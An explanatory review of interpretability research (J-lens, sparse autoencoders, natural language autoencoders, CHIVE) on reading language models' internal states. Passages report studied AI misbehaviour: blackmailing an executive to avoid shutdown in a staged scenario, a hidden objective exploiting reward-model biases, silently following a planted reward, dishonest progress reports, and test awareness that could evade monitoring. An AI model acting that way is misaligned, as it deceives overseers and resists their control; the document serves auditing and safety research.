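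In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals typically worked about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that swapping the animal doesn't change the answer just because the "spider" vector contains a little of "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth. But when Nanda and his students tried two-step questions on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. He thinks their questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model may connect directly. The evidence for a separate middle step is good for Claude but unsettled for Qwen.

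A planned rhyme behaved the same way as the animals. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme. This agrees with the earlier "rabbit" experiment, which used transcoder features. Nanda's team also tried to reproduce the poetry result on Qwen but could not.

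One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of those with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

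### The part of a state that affects the answer

These swaps show that J-lens vectors have effects, but the rest of the state might have the same ones. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for many concepts, each from the model's activity on "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, a measure of its squared length.

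They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped one item for another using each part separately, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

This result follows partly from the method. The J-lens selects directions that make the model say particular words, so we should expect those directions to affect what the model says. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the whole analysis starts from a measure of reportability and then finds properties that naturally go with it.

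The objection has less force for reasoning, because the J-lens's definition doesn't require a model to use "spider" as a middle step toward "8". For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers found the middle step's direction without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the same thing in different words. The part of this direction in the J-space held 10% to 15% of its variance, and swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

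### Three bands of layers

In roughly the first 38% of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, they contain concepts that are neither in the text nor about to appear in it, and the same concept often persists over several tokens. In the last few layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token.

In two Gemma models, He and colleagues saw label scores dip at 50% depth, which is within the middle band. If many features there represent concepts that match neither the input words nor the next output word, that could help explain the dip, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

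The first third of the layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read it. An experiment without the lens suggests that something does change at about 38% depth. The researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 a mixture of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the state varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From around 38% depth, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed.

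The boundaries are less clear in other models. Nanda's team found two or three overlapping bands in the middle of Qwen. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of open models with Anthropic's code, which showed no sharp three-part structure, though he says it is not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues report that the change is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers makes it look more abrupt. They also admit that they drew the upper boundary after seeing the data. These problems weaken the comparison with a brain more than they weaken the readouts, which can be useful without a sharp boundary.

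### How much of the activity is reportable

The J-space gives one of the few direct measurements relevant to premise 2, the claim that a large share of a capable model's computation concerns its own plans, intermediate results and progress. Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed Sonnet 4.5's states from J-lens vectors and counted how many they could add before another helped no more than a random direction. The count was typically about 25 in the middle band. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

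Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of 80 animals, the J-lens soon showed nearly all of them, including ones the model had not yet read. The most likely explanation is that the state represented the category and the lens translated it into many words. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared anywhere in the middle band, and only one or two at any single layer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) therefore suggest that the J-space holds something closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of independent contents. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the brain theory behind the comparison.

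SAE features show a similar pattern. The researchers projected each feature through the J-lens and checked whether the result was concentrated on a few words. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, the share that passed peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. The rest mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping. One was active on the variable in a countdown loop, another on the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another on section headings in academic papers. Text-based labels should work well for features like these, because what they track appears in the text.

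These figures count against the idea that *most* of what a model computes is about its own reasoning, but they measure something different from premise 2. The J-space includes concepts that come straight from the text rather than from the model's reasoning, such as the animals on the list. It also excludes any plans and partial results that the lens can't identify because no single token stands for them. The true share could therefore be lower or higher than the share in the J-space. The variance was also measured on ordinary text, and a model may behave differently on a hard proof.

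### How a small share can carry the reasoning

Variance measures how large a part of a state is, not how much later layers use it. A quiet signal can decide the outcome if the rest of the network is sensitive to it. In the middle band, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors by up to about ten times as much as random directions. Suppose that the J-space part has 7% of a state's squared length and a layer amplifies it tenfold, while the remainder passes through unamplified. The J-space part's share of the output is then

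$$\frac{0.07 \times 10^2}{0.07 \times 10^2 + 0.93} \approx 88\%.$$

A real MLP is more complicated, because its response to one direction depends on the rest of the state, but the calculation shows how 7% of the variance could dominate the computation that follows. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from and writing to them as ordinary patterns do.

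A small set of attention heads also seems to specialise in moving J-space content between tokens. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activity while it read a question, then asked the model whether it had detected an implanted thought. It named the concept in 54% of trials. When the researchers disabled 1% of the middle band's heads, chosen for how well they carried J-space content, the rate fell to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

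The most direct test was to remove the J-space. At every token, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was likely to say next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5. Yet it still classified sentiment, judged grammar and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

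The researchers say they cannot tell in advance whether a task will need the J-space. For example, performance fell sharply on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, although both depend on stored facts.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote a chain of thought than when it answered directly. This is probably because the model no longer has to hold a number internally once it has written it down. A written chain also gives the model several chances to recover from an error, which might explain some of the difference. Either way, text-based labels should cover more of the reasoning when a model writes out its steps.

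### Reactions to the model's own output

Besides partial results and plans, the J-lens also shows states that seem to concern what the model itself is saying. These appear mainly after developers train a model to act as an assistant. In one example, a user writes that they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain is gone. While Sonnet 4.5 is still reading that sentence, its J-space contains "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With 1,000 mg, a standard dose, it contains "safe". In the base model, the readout at the same point is "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The base model gives similar warnings once it starts to answer, so training seems to have changed when the assessment appears.

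Another test comes closer to a state about the model's own reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Right after that option, "BUT" was strong in the J-space. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the reply began with a false fact or gave another person a preference that didn't fit their situation. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, with no sign of an objection in the text.

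The comparison with another person's preference helps to separate a conflict with the model's own preferences from disagreement in general. This state would be hard to label from any collection of text, because the words around it are an ordinary choice followed by an ordinary argument. But the result is a correlation, so it doesn't show what the state does.

The team is more tentative about another example, in which they told the model not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. The J-lens usually showed the forbidden concept anyway. It also showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. The model may be registering its own failure, or the instruction itself may prompt these words.

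There is better evidence that changing such states changes behavior. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task with a question about its principles, but did not train it on how to behave in the task itself. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the J-space, even when nobody asked the model to reflect. Deleting 176 J-lens vectors for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, the deletion reversed only part of the improvement.

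### A feature whose texts suggest the wrong label

The J-lens can also label SAE features, by reading a feature's direction as if it were a state. For one feature, the result contradicts the top activating passages, which concern neutron capture by bismuth, a conference on graph algorithms in Tallinn and a measurement of the expansion of the universe. A reader would probably label the feature "technical exposition", but its J-lens readout is "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

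The feature is also active on a staged scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Claude described the scenario as a test in 10 of 50 runs instead of 28.

This is the best single example for premise 3, the claim that the activating texts share nothing that reveals the state, but it doesn't fully support that claim. The technical passages were hoaxes and April Fools' papers, so they did share the relevant property. A labeller that looked only at topic and style would have missed it, but one that checked the science might have noticed. The example is also a single feature that the researchers chose to present, so it can't show how often text-based labels go wrong like this.

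The steering result leaves some doubt about the new label too. Nanda raises the problem for a similar experiment on the same scenario, in which the team deleted the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model's rate of describing the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. An edit like this could change the model's behavior only by stopping it from writing certain words, since what it writes affects what it does. Nanda still expects some real effect, because before the deletion the model had not attempted blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

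For transcoder features, the lens can show both what a feature responds to and what it promotes. One feature responds to the concept of water in several languages together with common French words, and promotes "eau", French for water. The two readouts describe a step in translation without requiring any examples of text that activates the feature. The lens also gave sensible readouts for features involved in addition, which researchers had previously identified by plotting the features' activity on 10,000 sums.

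### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens can show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. In the email scenario it shows "black", and a reader has to guess that this is the beginning of "blackmail". Photosynthesis appears as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to about 12,700 whole words, using passages written so that each word would come next. The extended lens shows "blackmail" directly, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

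How much this matters depends on the language. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does this mean?" appeared in the J-lens when the model read lines of poetry, crossword clues, puns and gibberish, but much less often when it read Wikipedia articles. This pattern would probably be missed with an English vocabulary. When the team steered against these tokens, the model more often missed a pun or continued a poem without rhyming.

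Such a state would track the model's attempt to interpret a text. The examples that activate it have little in common except that they are hard to interpret, and a careful labeller might or might not recognise this. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. Deleting the tokens' directions had little effect, unlike steering against them, and steering can disrupt a model in unrelated ways.

A readout is also only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" do not show how the model relates the three. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and the researchers don't know whether those are noise or concepts that people fail to recognise.

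### Computation that bypasses the J-space

Even a correct word in the list may have no effect on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whatever they asked the model to do with it. When they swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

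Other information affects the output without appearing in the J-space. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, the J-lens showed essentially no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks. A text-based method might do better than the J-lens in this case, because position in a line is visible in the text.

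A plan could bypass the J-space in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior may become as automatic as inserting a line break if training reinforces it often enough, and the J-lens might then show nothing unusual. Nanda expects false alarms as well as misses, and recommends using the lens to generate explanations for a model's behavior that researchers can then test with other methods.

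## Translating internal states into sentences

A sentence could state how the words in a J-lens readout relate to one another. Several teams have trained language models to write such sentences. The model is given an internal vector where a word would normally go and learns to describe what the vector contains.

### Learning from known answers

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about a vector, such as "What language is this text in?" To train one, developers need questions whose answers they already know, usually because they can find them in the transcript. An oracle trained only on such questions may or may not be able to report a plan that does not appear in the transcript.

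Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10%. The oracles also confidently invented answers. Asked to explain a response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. An oracle can build a story around the question itself, so asking whether a model doubts its answer may produce a plausible account of doubt even if the model has none.

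In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to label its own SAE features from their directions, much as SAEExplainer does. It labelled them better than Qwen3-8B, a similar-sized model from another family, which suggests that a model has some advantage in reading its own vectors. But the training labels came from Neuronpedia, so Llama was learning to predict a text-matching labeller's output. The team examined 100 of its worst-scoring labels and found that only 27 were real failures by the trained model. Faults in the Neuronpedia labels were among the main causes of the rest.

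Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what a state does in the model's computation. The researchers replaced part of a model's activity on "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and trained models to predict whether the answer would change and to what. Qwen's predictions of its own results were exactly right in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for Llama's predictions of Qwen's results. However, Qwen still scored 60% without access to the inserted vector, so most of its success didn't depend on reading an internal state.

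### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in May 2026. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If $R(z)$ is its attempt, training minimises

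$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

An SAE also has to rebuild a vector from a restricted code. An NLA's code is English, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average vector $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

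If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies of the model under study. The verbalizer had never received a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. The team therefore began with supervised training. They cut passages of text at random points, took the vector at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the vectors.

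The second stage uses reinforcement learning and no summaries. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and training rewards the verbalizer for small reconstruction errors. For example, if "a question about American geography" gives an error of 0.4 for a vector from the Dallas prompt and "the capital of Texas comes next" gives 0.25, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the second. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty stops the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned in the first stage. By the end of training, NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

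### Whether the sentences still describe the text

An NLA describes one state on a single occasion, so it doesn't need a set of passages with something in common. Premise 3, the claim that activating texts share nothing that reveals the state, would therefore not by itself make an NLA fail. But training an NLA relies on text in other ways.

The summaries in the first stage describe the preceding text. Claude was instructed to list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, but it saw only the passage, not the vector. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating a reader who guesses a model's thoughts from its input. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs was ordinary pretraining-style text, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models, so states that arise mostly when a model works on a hard problem of its own may have been rare.

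The second stage rewards only reconstruction, and repeating the input is one way to reconstruct a vector. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "text inversion" and describes it as the usual objection to such methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations sometimes quoted the context word for word. Explanations have fewer than 500 tokens, so the verbalizer can't copy longer passages in full, but it could still fill most of an explanation with copied text.

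There is good evidence that a verbalizer does more than copy the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* tested twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The NLAs were trained on the original models, not the altered ones, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. A verbalizer might still guess the word from hints in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe the difference between the altered model's vectors and the original's, which should remove much of what both models took from the text. This also revealed the word for most of the models tested.

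Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few of its own vectors than when it read the text itself. These are still facts about the text, not about Qwen's reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 could infer them much better from the text alone.

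The most direct comparison with text-matching labels used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases and hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text that didn't mention the study. The SAE gave auditing agents features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. The NLA's explanations described the habits as known reward-model biases and sometimes named the study. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while the SAE did not reliably help.

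This supports the case against labels drawn from a fixed text collection, but the SAE seems to have failed because it lacked a feature, not because a label was wrong. The NLA also had an advantage because the team built it from the altered model, whose weights already contained the invented study. An NLA at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

The forum post that described the Redbubble feature also reports a less successful attempt to label SAE features with an NLA. Each feature's top passages were cut off at the token where the feature was most active, and an NLA described the model's vector there. A second model then wrote a label from those descriptions. The Redbubble feature's label was about product listings and selling guides, which is broader than "Redbubble" but still doesn't cover the software bug fix or the Indian bandit. Across all 40 features, these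 labels scored about the same as ordinary ones, close to chance.

This is weak evidence against NLAs because the post used few passages and its tests measured only the fit to activating text. Using passages also creates a problem for the method, because the vector at each token contains everything the model represents there, and the feature may be a small part of it. Neuronpedia more directly gives the feature's direction to the verbalizer, a method it calls "super unscientific". The results look reasonable, but the verbalizer learned from whole states, not single directions.

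### Editing an explanation to change the output

If an explanation describes something the model uses, editing the explanation should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, where circuit tracing had found the planned rhyme in Haiku 3.5, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference, and added it to the model's real vector:

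$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were incoherent. Replacing the whole vector with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when the NLA used the layer where the earlier study had found the plan.

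The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's explanations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered with the difference at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector.

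This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't contain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret it as a change in what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that steering could have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behavior also depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

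In a third case, the team gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and was relying on that result. The team confirmed this with a separate method, an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question and outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's output. The NLA identified a partial result, and its explanations gave a correct hint about that result's role.

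### Claims that nobody can check

The explanation that correctly mentioned a rabbit also contained lines of verse and remarks about a white jacket that were nowhere in the prompt. These are confabulations, false statements that read like observations. Confabulations are common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the accuracy of these explanations by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and having another model check each claim against the passage. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage didn't mention. True claims were also more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, and deleting them worsened the reconstruction more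 than deleting false ones, though this effect was too noisy to test individual claims. The team therefore reads explanations for recurring themes and gives little weight to single details.

All of these checks concern claims about the input text. Claims about what the model is thinking have no text to be compared with. The team did not measure an error rate for them and says that its results don't characterise them. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in the model's plans and doubts, because the claims that can be checked mostly repeat what a reader could learn from the transcript.

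The rules for spotting true claims may not carry over either. A theme such as "the model suspects a test" might recur over many tokens because the verbalizer has learned to write it whenever a prompt looks artificial. It would then pass the recurrence test and fit the context even if the model had no such suspicion.

Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a state, not that the description is true of it. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "the model is planning to deceive" for every state that occurs after a contradiction, the reconstructor could learn to turn that sentence into the right kind of vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it is unlikely that the wording carries much hidden information.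 But the test can't detect a consistent falsehood, because a false sentence keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

The team tried an indirect check for one such state, the suspicion that a conversation is a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged a transcript if any explanation suggested this suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The rate rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

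This shows that the explanations track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. In one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model often wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. The NLA measure of suspicion was lower there than the written measure, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a long response. But the explanations didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

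Training can reduce false claims about the text. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which a judge rewarded claims it could confirm from the context and penalised claims it could refute. Accuracy rose substantially, with little harm to most other abilities. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The judge can't confirm or refute claims about the model's thinking, so the reward doesn't apply to them. The training might make an NLA more reliable in general, but it could also make these unchecked claims more convincing without making them more accurate.

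### Maths problems solved in a single pass

When a model solves a math problem without writing any working, nobody knows exactly how it did so. But many math problems have only a few sensible methods and intermediate values, which partly makes up for the missing ground truth. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a forum post from June 2026, used this to test publicly available NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

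The models had to answer about 900 school competition problems immediately. The verbalizer turned the vector at the last token before the answer into an explanation, which language models graded. The results below are for the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of them. Qwen's NLA did much worse.

| What the explanation contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
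|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some irrelevant numbers. Most explanations were far less coherent. The post answers its own question with "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

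Even the good cases may be confabulations. A verbalizer that can work out the problem and the answer from the vector could invent a suitable method, and inventing one is easier when the answer is right. In a test described in the post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up explanations from the problem statements alone. The best of ten typically reconstructed the vector as well as the real explanation did, but a single attempt usually did not.

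The NLAs also handled numbers poorly. The post varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar would buy. For all three models, the average vector over the variants was closer to the real vectors than the NLA's reconstructions were. Gemma's NLA responded to the changes in price, but Qwen's seemed not to. An NLA that can barely distinguish 24 cents from 30 can't reliably describe a calculation that uses the price.

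Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for editing the explanation, steering Gemma with the matching edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from some other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the model where the steering is applied may be enough to correct a wrong answer. In one apparent success, Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. Replacing that idea with the correct one and steering with the difference led Gemma to answer 6.

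The test may understate what NLAs can do. The open models may do little reasoning in a single pass, which would leave little to find, and they may settle on an answer only after the layer the NLA reads. The test included no frontier model. The post also suggests that better reconstruction might fix some of the failures.

Bazzani and Mossing's results make that last hope less likely. They ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, with a lenient judge that looked for any technique plausible for the problem and answer. Scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then declined over the next 400 while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about reasoning may contribute too little to reconstruction to be worth the space. The J-lens results also support this explanation. In Sonnet 4.5, the part of a state that carried reportable concepts accounted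 for less than a tenth of its variance, so an NLA could in principle explain 80% of the variance and leave out that part entirely.

### Predicting what a model would do

Another way to test an explanation is to measure whether it is useful, without judging whether it is true. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in a model's responses to real users and looks for the cause by editing the prompt. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a function called `randomNum(max, min)` could return. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30, so the misleading names seem to have caused the error.

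The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. An agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also read Gemma's internal activity with one of three tools: an SAE with Neuronpedia's text-matching labels, or either of two newer methods, an activation oracle and an NLA.

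The table gives the probability that an agent rated a random true claim above a random false one, over 1,294 claims. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE labels | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, with different numbers of tool calls, and after another model spent a night improving the agents' instructions.

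The agents did use the tools' output. In one case, the NLA's explanations showed that Gemma consistently associated a piece of code with a wrong account of it, which helped the agent predict that removing the surrounding context would change nothing. In another, Gemma filled in the name of the streamer "xqc" because it was the default value of an unrelated tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly decided that the default didn't matter. Overall, the NLA made the agent more likely to predict no effect, which made it less accurate on true claims and more accurate on false ones.

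The main reason seems to be that the explanations described content but not its role in the behavior. They usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, both of which the agent could already see, but they described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%).

In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how far the result extends. The behaviors were mostly simple, such as a coding mistake, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. Researchers also often use these tools to ask what a model believed, not what would have changed its output. But a statement such as "the model viewed the bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it not seen the bypass that way, so it implies the kind of prediction that CHIVE tests. They conclude that causal claims based on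 these tools are only suggestive until someone checks them with an intervention.

Another defense is that NLAs are for generating hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this use, and it led them to a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began. The team suspected faulty training data, then found translated prompts that someone had paired with untranslated responses. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only descriptions of this behavior and three others from the same paper, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behavior, the cause the NLA had suggested was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A good explanation may therefore add less than it seems to, although it can still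 favor one guess over another.

Bazzani and Mossing explain the CHIVE result differently, suggesting that a vector may contain little information about what the model would have done with another prompt. They tested whether NLAs could detect when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this test, unlike most of their others, did not improve with better NLAs or with training beyond the first 100 steps. If the information isn't in the vector, even a perfect translation would leave out the state's role, and researchers would have to find that role by changing the prompt or the state and running the model again.
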